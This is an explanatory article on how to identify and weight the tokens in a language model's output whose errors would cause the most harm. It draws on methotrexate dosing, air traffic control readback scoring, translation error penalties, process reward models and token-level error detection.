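# Deciding Which Tokens Carry the Stakes in a Model's Output

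## What it means for a token to carry the stakes

A large language model is a neural network that writes text in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Some tokens in an answer matter more than others. When a model drafts directions for taking a medicine, an error in the greeting is harmless, but an error in the schedule can put the patient in hospital. Most methods for training models and scoring their output give both errors the same weight. Researchers have proposed many ways to identify the tokens that deserve more weight, but they disagree about which methods work.

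### Tokens and the training loss

A model takes the text so far, called the prefix, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Given the prefix "So long and thanks for", the example model in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again, so every token the model writes becomes part of the input for all the tokens after it.

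During training the model receives text that already exists. At each position t, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and takes the negative logarithm:

lossₜ = −log p(tokenₜ | prefix)

A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss for a text of T tokens is the plain average of these terms, and training adjusts the model to make it smaller:

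L = (1/T) · Σₜ lossₜ

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) write many training methods in a common form, in which a coefficient multiplies each token's part of the update. The coefficient is 1 for every token in both pretraining, where the model learns from a large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, where it learns from a smaller set of good example answers.

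This loss is larger when the model gives a token a lower probability, but it doesn't account for the harm an error would cause. Suppose a model gives "week" a probability of 0.5 where "day" would be dangerous, and gives "Take" a probability of 0.5 where "Use" would do just as well. Both positions have a loss of 0.69. In *An AI “Copilot” Can Reduce Prescription Errors That Put Patients at Risk* (Waikar, 2025), Mohsen Bayati, a Stanford professor who helped build a language model for pharmacy directions, says models "aren't penalized much during their training" for changing a schedule from weekly to daily.

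The obvious remedy is to multiply each term by a token weight, wₜ, and to divide by the sum of the weights:

L = Σₜ wₜ · lossₜ / Σₜ wₜ

Because of the division, only the ratios between weights matter. Doubling every weight changes nothing, and raising one token's weight reduces every other token's share of the training. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to train a model to interpret air traffic control instructions, with extra weight on the tokens for altitudes, headings, runways and aircraft callsigns.

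The formula does not specify where the weights come from, and they need not be related to harm. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) derives them from word statistics.

That paper's measure, TF-IDF, rates a word highly when it is frequent in one document and rare in the rest of the collection. This picks out informative words, so "methotrexate", a drug, would rank far above a common word like "week".

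### Reward, advantage and credit assignment

Developers usually follow these stages with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from a score called the reward. The reward may come from a program that checks the final answer, from people, or from a second model that imitates people's judgments. An outcome reward is one number for the whole answer, whereas a process reward scores each step. In the simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, the outcome reward multiplies the update for every token, so when an answer is correct, training reinforces its clumsy sentences along with its good ones.

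A token's advantage is the expected reward after the token, Q, minus the expected reward from the prefix before it, V. V averages over everything the model might write next. If a model solves a problem 60 percent of the time from some prefix, and 90 percent of the time once it has written "subtract", then "subtract" has an advantage of 0.3. Developers can't observe Q and V directly, so they estimate them with a second network, or by sampling continuations from the same point and averaging the results.

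Credit assignment means dividing responsibility for a result among the tokens or steps that led to it. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) counts 56 credit assignment methods for language models from January 2024 to July 2026. Credit assignment gets harder as answers get longer. A model may need about 500 tokens for an easy math problem and more than 30,000 for a hard competition problem, and in both cases the only feedback may be whether the final answer is right. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which Zhang considers crude but workable for shorter answers.

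### Stakes, and what they are not

The stakes of a token are the expected harm if a plausible alternative stood in its place, minus the expected harm of the text as written:

stakesₜ = E[harm | plausible alternative at t] − E[harm | text as written]

The E stands for an average over what could happen next, including the chance that a pharmacist catches the mistake before anyone takes a tablet.

This has the same form as a quantity Zhang defines for credit assignment: the expected difference in reward between the token the model wrote and a reference token, from the same starting point. Changing the reference token, or how the text continues afterwards, defines a different quantity, so anyone who measures stakes has to make the same choices. The plausible alternatives might be tokens to which the model assigns high probability or slips that human typists make, and these can produce quite different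 results. The result also depends on whether the rest of the text stays fixed or the model generates it again after the change.

The result can be negative. For example, if a text says "day" where it should say "week", most replacements make the patient safer. A large result, whether positive or negative, means that much depends on the word.

A wrong token doesn't always have high stakes, though being wrong is the property people most often mistake for stakes. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that about 1 percent of medication errors have adverse consequences. Scores that measure how many words an output shares with a reference text cannot separate those errors from the harmless ones. In an example from the paper, turning "every 4 hours" into "every 12 hours" changes only one word, so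 most of the overlap remains. Correct tokens can also have high stakes, as a correct dose does, because many other numbers in its place would cause harm.

Influence is how much a token changes the rest of the output or the final result, whether or not harm follows. Opening words tend to have a lot of influence. A model that begins with "Your" will write a different sentence from one that begins with "Take", though both sentences may give the same advice. The last word of an answer can't affect later text, but it may determine how often someone takes a drug.

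Attention is also a poor guide. Readers slow down at long or unfamiliar words, which are not always the dangerous ones. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, attention is the set of weights that determine how much the network draws on other tokens as it processes each one. A large weight doesn't necessarily mean that a token is important. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98 percent of attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention. That token usually carries little meaning. A common explanation is that each head's weights must add up to 1, so when nothing in the prefix is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere.

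### A worked example

A model correctly writes "Take 10 mg of methotrexate once a week" for a patient with psoriasis. FDA's *Methotrexate tablets, for oral use*, the official US prescribing information, recommends 10 to 25 mg once weekly for psoriasis, with a maximum of 30 mg per week. If "day" replaces "week", the patient takes 70 mg per week.

The May 2026 version of the FDA boxed warning lists deaths among patients who mistakenly took methotrexate tablets once a day. According to Swissmedic's *Oral methotrexate and risk of unintentional overdose due to medication errors*, taking a normal weekly dose every day causes severe and sometimes fatal poisoning. The UK medicines regulator, in *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020), counted 11 British reports of serious toxicity from accidental daily dosing between January 2006 and July 2020.

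The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. Harm runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is certain death. The sentence as written has an expected harm of 1, from the side effects of the correct dose. When another token replaces "week", it is "day" 90% of the time, with an expected harm of 40, and "month" 10% of the time, with an expected harm of 10. The stakes of "week" are then 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 36.

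The table gives similar estimates for the other words. It treats each word as one token, although a real tokenizer would probably split "methotrexate" into several. Since every word in the sentence is correct, the column for being wrong shows how often the model would make an error at that position. Influence is the share of later words that would change if the model had to continue from a different token.

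| Token | Stakes | Errors per 1,000 drafts | Influence on later words | Share of reader's attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 0 | 8 | 0.7 | 8% |
| 10 | 7 | 20 | 0.1 | 20% |
| mg | 5 | 4 | 0.1 | 8% |
| of | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 3% |
| methotrexate | 15 | 2 | 0.5 | 40% |
| once | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 8% |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 3% |
| week | 36 | 5 | 0 | 10% |

A different token ranks highest in each column. "Week" has the highest stakes, the model errs most often on "10", "Take" has the most influence, and "methotrexate" gets the most attention from the reader. A method that used influence as a stand-in for stakes would put the most effort into "Take", where no plausible change does any harm, and none into "week".

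Using the stakes to weight the loss can shift training considerably. If each token's weight is 1 plus its stakes, so that harmless words still count, the weights add up to 74. The token "week" accounts for 37 of that, or half, compared with one eighth under equal weighting.

The example also shows how stakes differ from advantage, even when the reward measures only harm. If the reward is minus the harm and the model gives "week" a probability of 0.995, in line with its 5 errors per 1,000 drafts, the advantage of "week" is only 0.005 × 36 = 0.18, because the model rarely writes anything else. The same calculation for "10" gives 0.020 × 7 = 0.14, nearly as much. A pharmacy deciding where to place its checks might well prefer these smaller numbers, since they reflect the harm this model is likely to do, though they are a poor guide to how bad an error would be.

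The scores for the word "week" depend on its context. In "see you next week" its stakes are close to zero. *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* notes that some cancer patients can need methotrexate every day, and for them "week" might be the mistake. The danger can also involve more than one token. A typist who writes "once daily" instead of "once a week" has replaced two words together, so many researchers work with spans, which are continuous stretches of tokens that a person or system has marked.

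Researchers hold roughly six views on how to find the tokens or spans that matter. Some would have experts fix the weights in advance, as air traffic controllers can for altitudes and pharmacists for doses. Others would ask people to mark the important parts of each text, or have a training procedure learn the weights from outcomes. Still others would change the text and measure the effect, or infer importance from the model's own signals, such as token entropy, which measures how spread out its next-token probabilities are. Some would treat every token alike. They disagree about whether a procedure can learn the weights without bias, whether annotators who mark different tokens are making mistakes or noticing different things, and whether weighting the chosen tokens makes models safer.

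## The case for weights set by experts

How much harm a word can do depends on facts outside the text. The words "climb flight level 250" don't show that another aircraft is cruising at flight level 350, and "once a week" doesn't show what daily methotrexate does to a patient. Controllers and pharmacists know such facts before a model writes anything, so the simplest proposal is to ask them which items matter and fix the weights in advance.

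Weights set by experts are most appealing where disasters are rare. A procedure that learned its weights from outcomes would need data from many collisions, or very good simulations of them, to weight runway numbers heavily. Experts already know from past accidents and their training that these numbers matter. Anyone can also read a table of weights, dispute an entry and change it.

Aviation regulators already do something similar. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) lists the items that pilots must always repeat to the controller, a practice called readback. They include runway instructions, altimeter settings, flight levels, headings, speeds and new radio channels. The controller corrects any discrepancy in the readback at once. For other instructions, including conditional ones, a clear acknowledgement is enough. The regulation doesn't rank the items on the list,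 so it can't supply weights by itself.

### How controllers rated the items

Chang and colleagues surveyed 40 air traffic controllers, 30 in China, 5 in Singapore and 5 in India, to rank nine kinds of information. The controllers rated each kind from 0 to 10 according to how serious it would be to miss or misinterpret it. The researchers divided each average rating by the highest average, then sorted the results into a few tiers to keep people from reading too much into small differences.

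| Item | Average rating | Middle half of ratings | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 8.82 | 8–10 | 1.0 |
| Runway | 8.82 | 8–10 | 1.0 |
| Callsign | 8.78 | 8–10 | 1.0 |
| Heading | 7.15 | 6–9 | 0.8 |
| Taxiway | 6.67 | 5.5–8 | 0.8 |
| Waypoint | 6.65 | 5.5–8 | 0.8 |
| Condition | 5.10 | 4–6.5 | 0.5 |
| Frequency | 3.90 | 2.5–5.5 | 0.4 |
| Speed | 2.55 | 0.5–4 | 0.4 |

A condition is a phrase, such as "after passing ALPHA", that specifies when or how the pilot should carry out the instruction. The researchers themselves chose the weights for items outside the survey: 0.2 for the name of a control unit, 0.4 for references to other traffic, and 0 for greetings and filler words. All these weights reflect how bad an error would be but not how often it happens, so they are rough estimates of stakes.

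The team then built two tests. In the first, a model has to recover the labels that five controllers gave to the actions and items in 500 instructions from American and European radio traffic. The second contains 1,000 pilot readbacks, which the researchers made by altering correct ones in controlled ways. Of these, 300 are harmless, including some with an added "uh" or a number in a different format. Another 300 contain a high-risk error, such as a dropped condition or a wrong frequency, and 300 contain a critical one, such as a wrong altitude. The last 100 are extreme cases with at least two critical errors. The model has to say whether each readback is correct and, if not, how serious the error is.

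### Linear and geometric scoring

Once the items have weights, the obvious score for an instruction is the share of the total weight that the model recovered. If mᵢ is 1 when item i is right and 0 when it is wrong or missing, then:

linear score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Chang and colleagues prefer a weighted geometric mean:

geometric score = exp( Σ wᵢ · log(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ )

The constant ε, set to 0.00001, is needed because the logarithm of 0 is undefined. Averaging logarithms and then taking the exponential amounts to multiplying the items together, so a single value near zero lowers the whole score. If a model misses a fraction f of the weight, its linear score is 1 − f and its geometric score is about 10 to the power of −5f.

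If a controller says "descend flight level 240" and the model writes 250, the linear score is 0.68 and the geometric score is 0.02. If the model writes "singapore tower" for "singapore ground", the scores are 0.92 and 0.39.

A score of 0.68 makes the first output look about two-thirds safe, but the aircraft would still descend to the wrong level. The correct callsign doesn't reduce that danger, and even ensures that the intended aircraft carries out the wrong instruction. Likewise, when a machine needs every part to work, engineers multiply the reliabilities of independent parts, because a sound pump can't make up for a broken valve. With a linear score, however, a model can make up for a lost altitude by getting a few frequencies and waypoints right.

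The controllers' own judgments fit this argument. Five controllers rated how well each of 200 model outputs preserved the instruction's meaning. The geometric score correlated with their ratings at 0.68, compared with 0.59 for the linear score. Ordinary F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the true labels it found, correlated at only 0.44. A weighted F1 reached 0.53, so the weights account for only part of the improvement. The rest came from scoring items together with the action they belong to and from the geometric formula.

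However, the formula can give odd results because the score depends on the share of the weight that is missing, and so on the length of the instruction. An instruction to contact another control unit has a callsign, a frequency and a unit name, with weights that add up to 1.6. Missing the frequency gives a score of about 0.06. A clearance with a callsign, runway, waypoint and condition has a total weight of 3.3, and missing the runway gives about 0.03. The two scores are close, although the controllers considered a runway error far more serious.

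The choice of ε also affects individual scores. With ε at 0.001, the wrong altitude would score 0.11 instead of 0.02. Chang and colleagues report that varying ε across four orders of magnitude changed neither the models' scores nor their rankings. Stable rankings are plausible, but stable scores are surprising because the formula gives every partly correct instruction a higher score as ε grows.

### What the models missed

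In April 2026 the team gave the extraction test to eight models without any worked examples. The best, gpt-5.4, had an F1 of 0.737 and a geometric score of 0.541, and it extracted everything correctly from 44 percent of the instructions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 0.308 and 0.109. Chang and colleagues take the gap between the two measures as a sign that ordinary scores overstate reliability, but the gap alone is weak evidence because a harsher formula would give lower numbers however the models performed.

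Of the actions with a geometric score below 0.10, 61 percent were missing only one item. The most common omission was a condition, missing from half of these actions. "Climb to FL350" and "climb to FL350 after RIVER" share most of their words, but a pilot who hears only the first may climb too early.

The readback test also separated models that the extraction test did not. On the extraction test, gpt-4o-mini and qwen-plus had nearly equal geometric scores, 0.338 and 0.343. On the readback test, gpt-4o-mini assigned too low a risk level to 45.9 percent of the readbacks, compared with 4.9 percent for qwen-plus. Only faulty readbacks can be underrated, and among the 700 faulty ones the rates were about 66 and 7 percent.

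Some of this difference came from the prompt. When the researchers added rules and examples that explained the risk levels, gpt-4o-mini's rate also fell to 4.9 percent. A model can also have a low rate and still judge risk poorly. Without these additions, Llama-3.1-8B underrated 3.1 percent of readbacks but chose the right level for only 24 percent, which suggests it rated most of them too high.

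### Training with the experts' weights

If experts know which items matter, their weights might improve training as well as scoring. Chang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two versions of Qwen3-8B on 2,035 labelled instructions, one with the plain loss and one with the weighted loss.

| Result on the 500 test instructions | Plain loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Strict recovery (every action and item right) | 0.396 | 0.584 |
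| Geometric score | 0.515 | 0.686 |
| Ordinary F1 | 0.700 | 0.772 |
| Share of headings recovered | 0.208 | 0.677 |

The rise in F1, which treats all the labels equally, suggests that the model did not improve on the critical items at the expense of the others, a trade-off one might expect from this training. The researchers conclude that the weighting improved general accuracy and also directed more of the model's capacity to the critical items.

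The weighted model's advantage may also come from extra training, since it went through the training data three times and the plain-loss model went through it twice. With so few examples, an extra pass could help considerably, and it would tend to raise every measure, including F1. In the appendix, the plain model's name includes "fast" and the weighted model's name ends in "v3", so the team may have put more work into the weighted one. The large jump in headings looks more like an effect of the weights, because headings were among the items weighted most heavily in the loss. Two other models also improved greatly after training with the weighted loss, but the team did not train plain-loss versions of them for comparison.

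With rules and examples in its prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a geometric score of 0.707 without any fine-tuning, slightly above the weighted Qwen3-8B. The original Qwen3-8B reached only 0.489 with the same kind of prompt, so for a small model, training helped more than prompting.

### Severity weights in translation

Translators have worked with expert weights for longer. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme from 2014, an evaluator assigns each error in a translation a type and a severity. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) gives default penalties of 0 for a neutral remark, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A major error seriously affects how well readers can understand or use the text. A critical error makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or creates a risk of serious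 physical, financial or reputational harm. Clients can also weight the types of error, for example by counting accuracy more heavily in a contract and style more heavily in an advertisement.

The standard score is the total penalty divided by the number of words. Because it is linear, a critical error can average out. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a client might accept 28 penalty points per 1,000 words in technical help pages and 5 in a legal translation. A 1,000-word help page with one critical error has 25 points and passes. A 5,000-word contract with the same error has 5 points per 1,000 words and also passes. Many organisations therefore add a rule that a single critical error fails the whole translation, which has the same purpose as the geometric score and is easier to explain.

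The penalties differ between organisations. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* describes the version used at Unbabel, a translation company, where the critical penalty is 10. The European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation uses penalties of 50, 150 and 1,500 in *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024). The table shows each set divided by its penalty for a minor error.

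| Scheme | Minor | Major | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQM default, Lommel and colleagues | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Unbabel, *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation | 1 | 3 | 30 |

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) fixed the penalty for a minor error at 1 and tried penalties from 1 to 10 for a major error. They chose 5 because it best balanced keeping the ranking of translation systems stable with telling the systems apart. So even this widely shared figure doesn't come from a measurement of harm. They also dropped the critical level, since its definition often depends on context and they expected annotators to apply it subjectively. They set a penalty of 0.1 for most minor punctuation errors, but a missing comma that changes the meaning, such as the one in "Let's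 eat, grandma", counts as a major error.

Translation research gives good evidence for relying on experts. In the same study, professional translators using MQM ranked a human translation from Chinese second of ten, whereas crowd workers had ranked it last of nine. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had professional linguists annotate translations from English into Russian. The linguists found 4.66 errors per segment, compared with 0.65 in the standard annotations of the same texts. They also spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each segment, compared with 34 seconds, so time may explain part of the difference. Popov and colleagues consider the division into major and minor errors too coarse and use five levels of severity.

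The evidence for fixed penalties is weaker. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to mark major and minor errors and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. Ranking the systems by these overall scores matched a high-quality MQM ranking more closely than ranking them by the sum of the same annotators' penalties, even though the MQM ranking also used summed penalties. One reason may be that a single mistake can affect several words. When a translator picks the wrong German verb, the auxiliary may be wrong as well, and the annotator marks the same error twice.

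### How far to trust the numbers

The controllers agreed closely about the most important items and much less about those in the middle. The variance of their ratings was 1.15 for callsigns and 6.40 for conditions. When they graded a readback that dropped a condition, half chose "high", which the test treats as correct, but 45 percent chose "critical" or "extreme". Chang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to context and report a reliability of 0.87 for the averaged ratings. Whether such disagreement is noise or information is a separate dispute, which also arises over translation errors.

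The wording of the question also affected the ratings. The controllers rated callsigns (8.78) above headings (7.15) when asked about kinds of information in general, but rated heading errors (8.20) above callsign errors (7.20) when asked about specific recognition errors.

An earlier survey shows that weights can vary widely within one profession. Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, asked five tower controllers in Beijing about instructions to aircraft on the ground. Their ratings gave conditions a weight of 0.95, nearly twice the later weight of 0.50. Conditions may well matter more on the ground, where they can keep an aircraft off a runway. If a model misses the condition in an instruction that also contains a callsign and an altitude, the geometric score is 0.10 with the later weight and 0.02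 with the earlier one.

Chang and colleagues reply that their conclusions don't depend on the exact weights. Raising or lowering the weights of the most important items by 20 percent hardly changed the scores. Giving every item the same weight lowered gpt-5.4's score only from 0.541 to 0.530 and left the order of the eight models unchanged. This is reassuring about the rankings, but it also means the controllers' ratings added little to them. The experts contributed more by helping to decide which items count at all. The weights might still matter more in training, but the study doesn't include a model trained with equal weights on all the listed items, which would help to settle that.

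The ratings may also understate the differences. On the controllers' scale, a callsign has only 2.5 times the weight of a frequency, whereas MQM's default penalty for a critical error is 25 times that for a minor one. Lommel and colleagues recommend exponential steps because the risk grows quickly with each level. A scale from 0 to 10 leaves little room for such steps, and nobody asked the controllers how many wrong frequencies would be as bad as one wrong altitude.

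The training experiment also risks circularity, since the same judgments of importance shape both the loss and the main score. A model trained to favour altitudes will do well on a test that favours altitudes. Chang and colleagues answer by pointing to the 200 outputs that controllers rated separately. They also showed controllers pairs of outputs in which the one with the higher F1 had lost a critical item. The geometric score matched the controllers' choices in 76 percent of pairs, the linear score in 64 percent and F1 in 41 percent. F1's low result is unsurprising, since the pairs were built to make F1 fail.

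These checks support the score, but they don't show that controllers would prefer the model trained with the weighted loss, because the study reports no ratings that compare the two trained models. The rise in F1 and in strict recovery is better evidence on that point, because neither metric uses the weights. Neither result shows how much the extra pass through the data contributed.

Finally, every new field needs its own experts. *Preliminary Stage*, a tutorial on MQM, makes the same point about translation: an error that is critical in one project can be minor in another. Chang and colleagues accept this requirement and argue that experts can replace the list of actions, the items and the weights while keeping the same scoring formula. They haven't tested this outside air traffic control. For medicine, they suggest high weights for the drug's name, the dosage, allergies, the part of the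 body and the severity of symptoms. That list would leave out the word "week" in the methotrexate prescription unless "dosage" covers how often the patient takes the drug.

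## The case for people marking steps and spans

The case for human marking rests on people's ability to catch errors in words that a list of important items leaves out. For example, a pharmacist reading finished directions can circle "week" if it is wrong, even if the list doesn't include that word. Marks also show which part of an answer to fix, which a single score for the whole answer can't do.

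The difference is largest in long answers. If a solution has 20 steps, a score of "wrong" doesn't show which step is at fault, but a mark on that step does. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, add that most attempts at hard problems contain an error, so scoring another one "wrong" provides little information.

Unlike a fixed weight for a word, readers also take context into account, and they can give reasons. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people highlighted the passages they liked or disliked in two answers and ticked boxes to explain why.

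### How process supervision works

Process supervision means training with a label for each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI built the best-known example with a version of GPT-4 that solved competition math problems. They first fine-tuned the model to write one step per line, so that a line break marked the end of each step.

People then labelled each step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They could see the right final answer but not a worked solution. A worked solution might have biased them towards one method.

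In one of the team's examples, 20 students scored 80 on a test, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100, and the model had to find the average. It correctly wrote the total as 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2. On a later line it incorrectly rewrote this as 80 × (20 + 1) + 90 × 8 + 100 and got an average of 83.33 instead of 84. An outcome reward would penalise the whole solution, including the correct lines at the start. A labeller would accept those lines, mark the incorrect one as negative and stop there.

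Labellers stopped at the first error because this kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Both methods show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and process supervision adds only the mistake's location. Stopping there also limited the labelling work, since anyone who checks a solution without an answer key has to look for the first mistake anyway. Steps after an error can be hard to judge too. In the example, the model goes on to calculate that 80 × 21 is 1,680, which is correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

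Stopping at the first error does little damage in math, where one false step usually ruins the answer. It would be riskier in directions for a patient. If the first error is a clumsy storage instruction and the second is telling the patient to take methotrexate daily, the labeller never reaches the second.

The labels serve to train a process reward model, or PRM. This is a language model that reads the problem and the solution so far, and at the end of each step predicts the label a person would give. Training uses the ordinary loss, with the label as the next token. To score a complete solution, Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the individual steps are correct:

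score = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

Multiplying the probabilities of ten steps at 0.98 each gives a score of 0.82. If one of them falls to 0.1, the score drops to 0.08, so a single bad step can ruin a solution's score, much as a lost altitude ruins the geometric score for air traffic control. The product also slightly disadvantages long solutions, since 30 steps at 0.98 give only 0.55. The choice of formula mattered little in practice. Using the lowest step probability instead of the product lowered the share of problems solved from 78.2 to 77.6 percent.

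### Step labels against outcome labels

The team collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. It mostly showed labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current PRM rated highly, because each contained a mistake the PRM had missed. In a smaller experiment, labelling solutions selected in this kind of way was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions at random.

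For the main test, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The PRM picked the highest-scoring solution to each problem, a method called best-of-N, and a program checked its final answer. Lightman and colleagues tested an outcome reward model (ORM), which learns only whether whole solutions are correct, in the same way. They report that the PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the problems, compared with 72.4 percent for the ORM and 69.6 percent for a majority vote among the answers. On 234 questions from newer science and math exams, the figures were 72.9, 63.8 and 61.3 percent.

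This comparison is imperfect because the two reward models were trained on different data. The ORM's training set had roughly ten times as many solutions, but they hadn't been selected for being deceptive. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which every reward model was trained on the same solutions. They used the large PRM to label the solutions because human labels would have cost too much.

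Lightman and colleagues were unsure which outcome reward model (ORM) was the fair baseline for the process reward model (PRM). An ORM that learns from checked final answers also learns to approve solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. An ORM that learns from the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution mostly avoids this problem, and it did noticeably better. They consider the second ORM the more relevant baseline but invite readers to draw their own conclusions.

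Step labels beat both versions at every amount of data, which is good evidence that knowing where an error occurs helps. Part of their advantage over answer checking comes from cleaner verdicts, so that gap overstates how much the location helps. The controlled experiment also provides little evidence about human labellers in particular, because a model supplied the labels.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that the two kinds of supervision led to similar error rates on grade-school math. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI attribute this to the small number of step labels. Their own curves support that explanation, because the gap between the two kinds of supervision grew with more data.

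OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) cites another benefit of the method, that it trains a model to reason in ways people endorse. The experiments didn't test this, because they trained reward models to choose among finished solutions and left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged. For the same reason, they couldn't show whether that model would learn to game the step rewards.

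### Different errors, different lengths

Math solutions divide naturally into steps, but ordinary prose doesn't, and an answer can be bad in several ways at once. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked people to mark three kinds of problem in answers of roughly a paragraph. They trained a separate reward model for each kind:

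| Problem | Unit that receives a reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence | 0.3 |
| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 0.3 |

The units are longer than the spans people marked. Annotators often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one.

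During reinforcement learning, each reward arrives at the last token of its unit:

rewardₜ = Σₖ wₖ · Rₖ(unit of type k that ends at t) − β · log(pₜ / pₜ⁰)

Here Rₖ is the output of reward model k. For relevance and facts, it is +1 if the reward model finds no error and −1 if it does, so a sentence flagged as false adds −0.5 to the reward. The last term discourages the model being trained from drifting too far from its starting point, by comparing the probability it now gives the token, pₜ, with the one it gave before training, pₜ⁰. The penalty for a false sentence is applied to its final token, often a full stop, and the training algorithm has to determine which earlier words were responsible.

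The usual alternative to marking is to ask people which of two answers they prefer. Wu and colleagues report that marking and comparing both took about six minutes per question, while writing a good answer took about 15. In those six minutes, an annotator compared four answers in six pairs but marked and corrected only one.

Human evaluators found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text in answers from the model trained on marks than in answers from the one trained on preferences. The difference in overall quality was smaller. On 200 test questions, evaluators preferred the first model's answer 61 times and the second's 49 times, and called the rest ties. That margin could easily arise by chance. But the second model was trained on this same kind of judgment, so even a tie would be a respectable result for marking.

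The weights the researchers chose also affected what the model learned from the marks. When they lowered the weight for relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, the average answer grew from 75 to 110 words or tokens, and the share of sentences that passed the factual reward model rose from 76 to 86 percent. When they removed the relevance reward entirely, the model copied long stretches of its source passages. Annotators can mark a sentence as irrelevant or false, but somebody still has to decide how many irrelevant phrases are as bad as one false sentence.

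### Models take over the marking

Careful reading is slow, and *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) considers expert review impossible to scale, though faithful to what people want and hard to game. One response is to use people sparingly. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that start from a few thousand human examples and expand them automatically, or that consult a person only when the automatic labels are uncertain. Another is to have models do all the marking. *LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth, a collection of answers with marked hallucinations (false or unsupported statements), by having a Qwen model mark answers from three more systems.

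In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) use models to produce both training and test labels. Their system, TokenHD, looks for reasoning errors and doesn't need solutions divided into steps. A written rubric defines what counts as an error: a wrong calculation, an invalid inference, an unsupported claim, or a false intermediate result that invalidates what follows. Under the rubric, annotators should mark the smallest span that contains the error and leave redundant but valid steps unmarked.

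Four models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, read each solution several times and copy out the passages they consider wrong. Only 64 percent of the copied passages match the solution word for word, so the researchers have o4-mini repair the copies, which raises the figure to 98 percent. Every token that overlaps a marked passage gets a 1, and the rest get a 0. The researchers average these labels across readings and then across models, giving more weight to the models that best match a set of reference labels. o4-mini matches them best and gets about 60 percent of the total weight.

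A small model, the detector, then learns to predict each token's averaged label. Errors are rare, so the detector could do fairly well by calling every token correct. To prevent this, the training loss weights error tokens by the share of tokens that are correct, and correct tokens by the share that are errors. If 5 percent of the tokens in a solution are wrong, each wrong token gets 19 times the weight of a correct one. These weights depend on how rare errors are, not on how much harm they cause.

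On faulty solutions to 500 math problems, the largest detector, with 8 billion parameters, reached a token-level F1 of 64.6 percent. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model four times its size and one of its teachers, reached 55.1 percent, and o4-mini reached 71.4 percent. A math process reward model (PRM) with 72 billion parameters reached only 34.6 percent, but the scoring method put it at a disadvantage. Min and colleagues gave each step's score to every token in the step, so a PRM that found exactly the right step would still lose precision for each correct token in it.

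Their self-correction test is a better guide to how useful finer marks are. They gave GPT-4o-mini its own wrong solutions and up to three attempts to fix them.

| Hint | Solutions corrected |
|---|---|
| Only that the answer was wrong | 16.9% |
| Suspect paragraphs | 19.1% |
| Suspect tokens | 19.9% |
| Reference error spans | 20.3% |

The detector's marks were almost as useful as the reference marks, and a little more useful than marks on whole paragraphs. But even the reference marks helped with only 3.4 percent of the solutions. GPT-4o-mini apparently failed mostly because it couldn't do the math, even when the mistake was marked.

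### Linking tokens to requirements

An answer can also fail by ignoring an instruction. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) deals with prompts that list requirements, such as "do not include the word 'ride'". Early in training, a model rarely earns a reward that requires satisfying the whole list. It earns a reward more often if the reward is based on the share of requirements satisfied, but then two answers that fail in different ways can get the same score.

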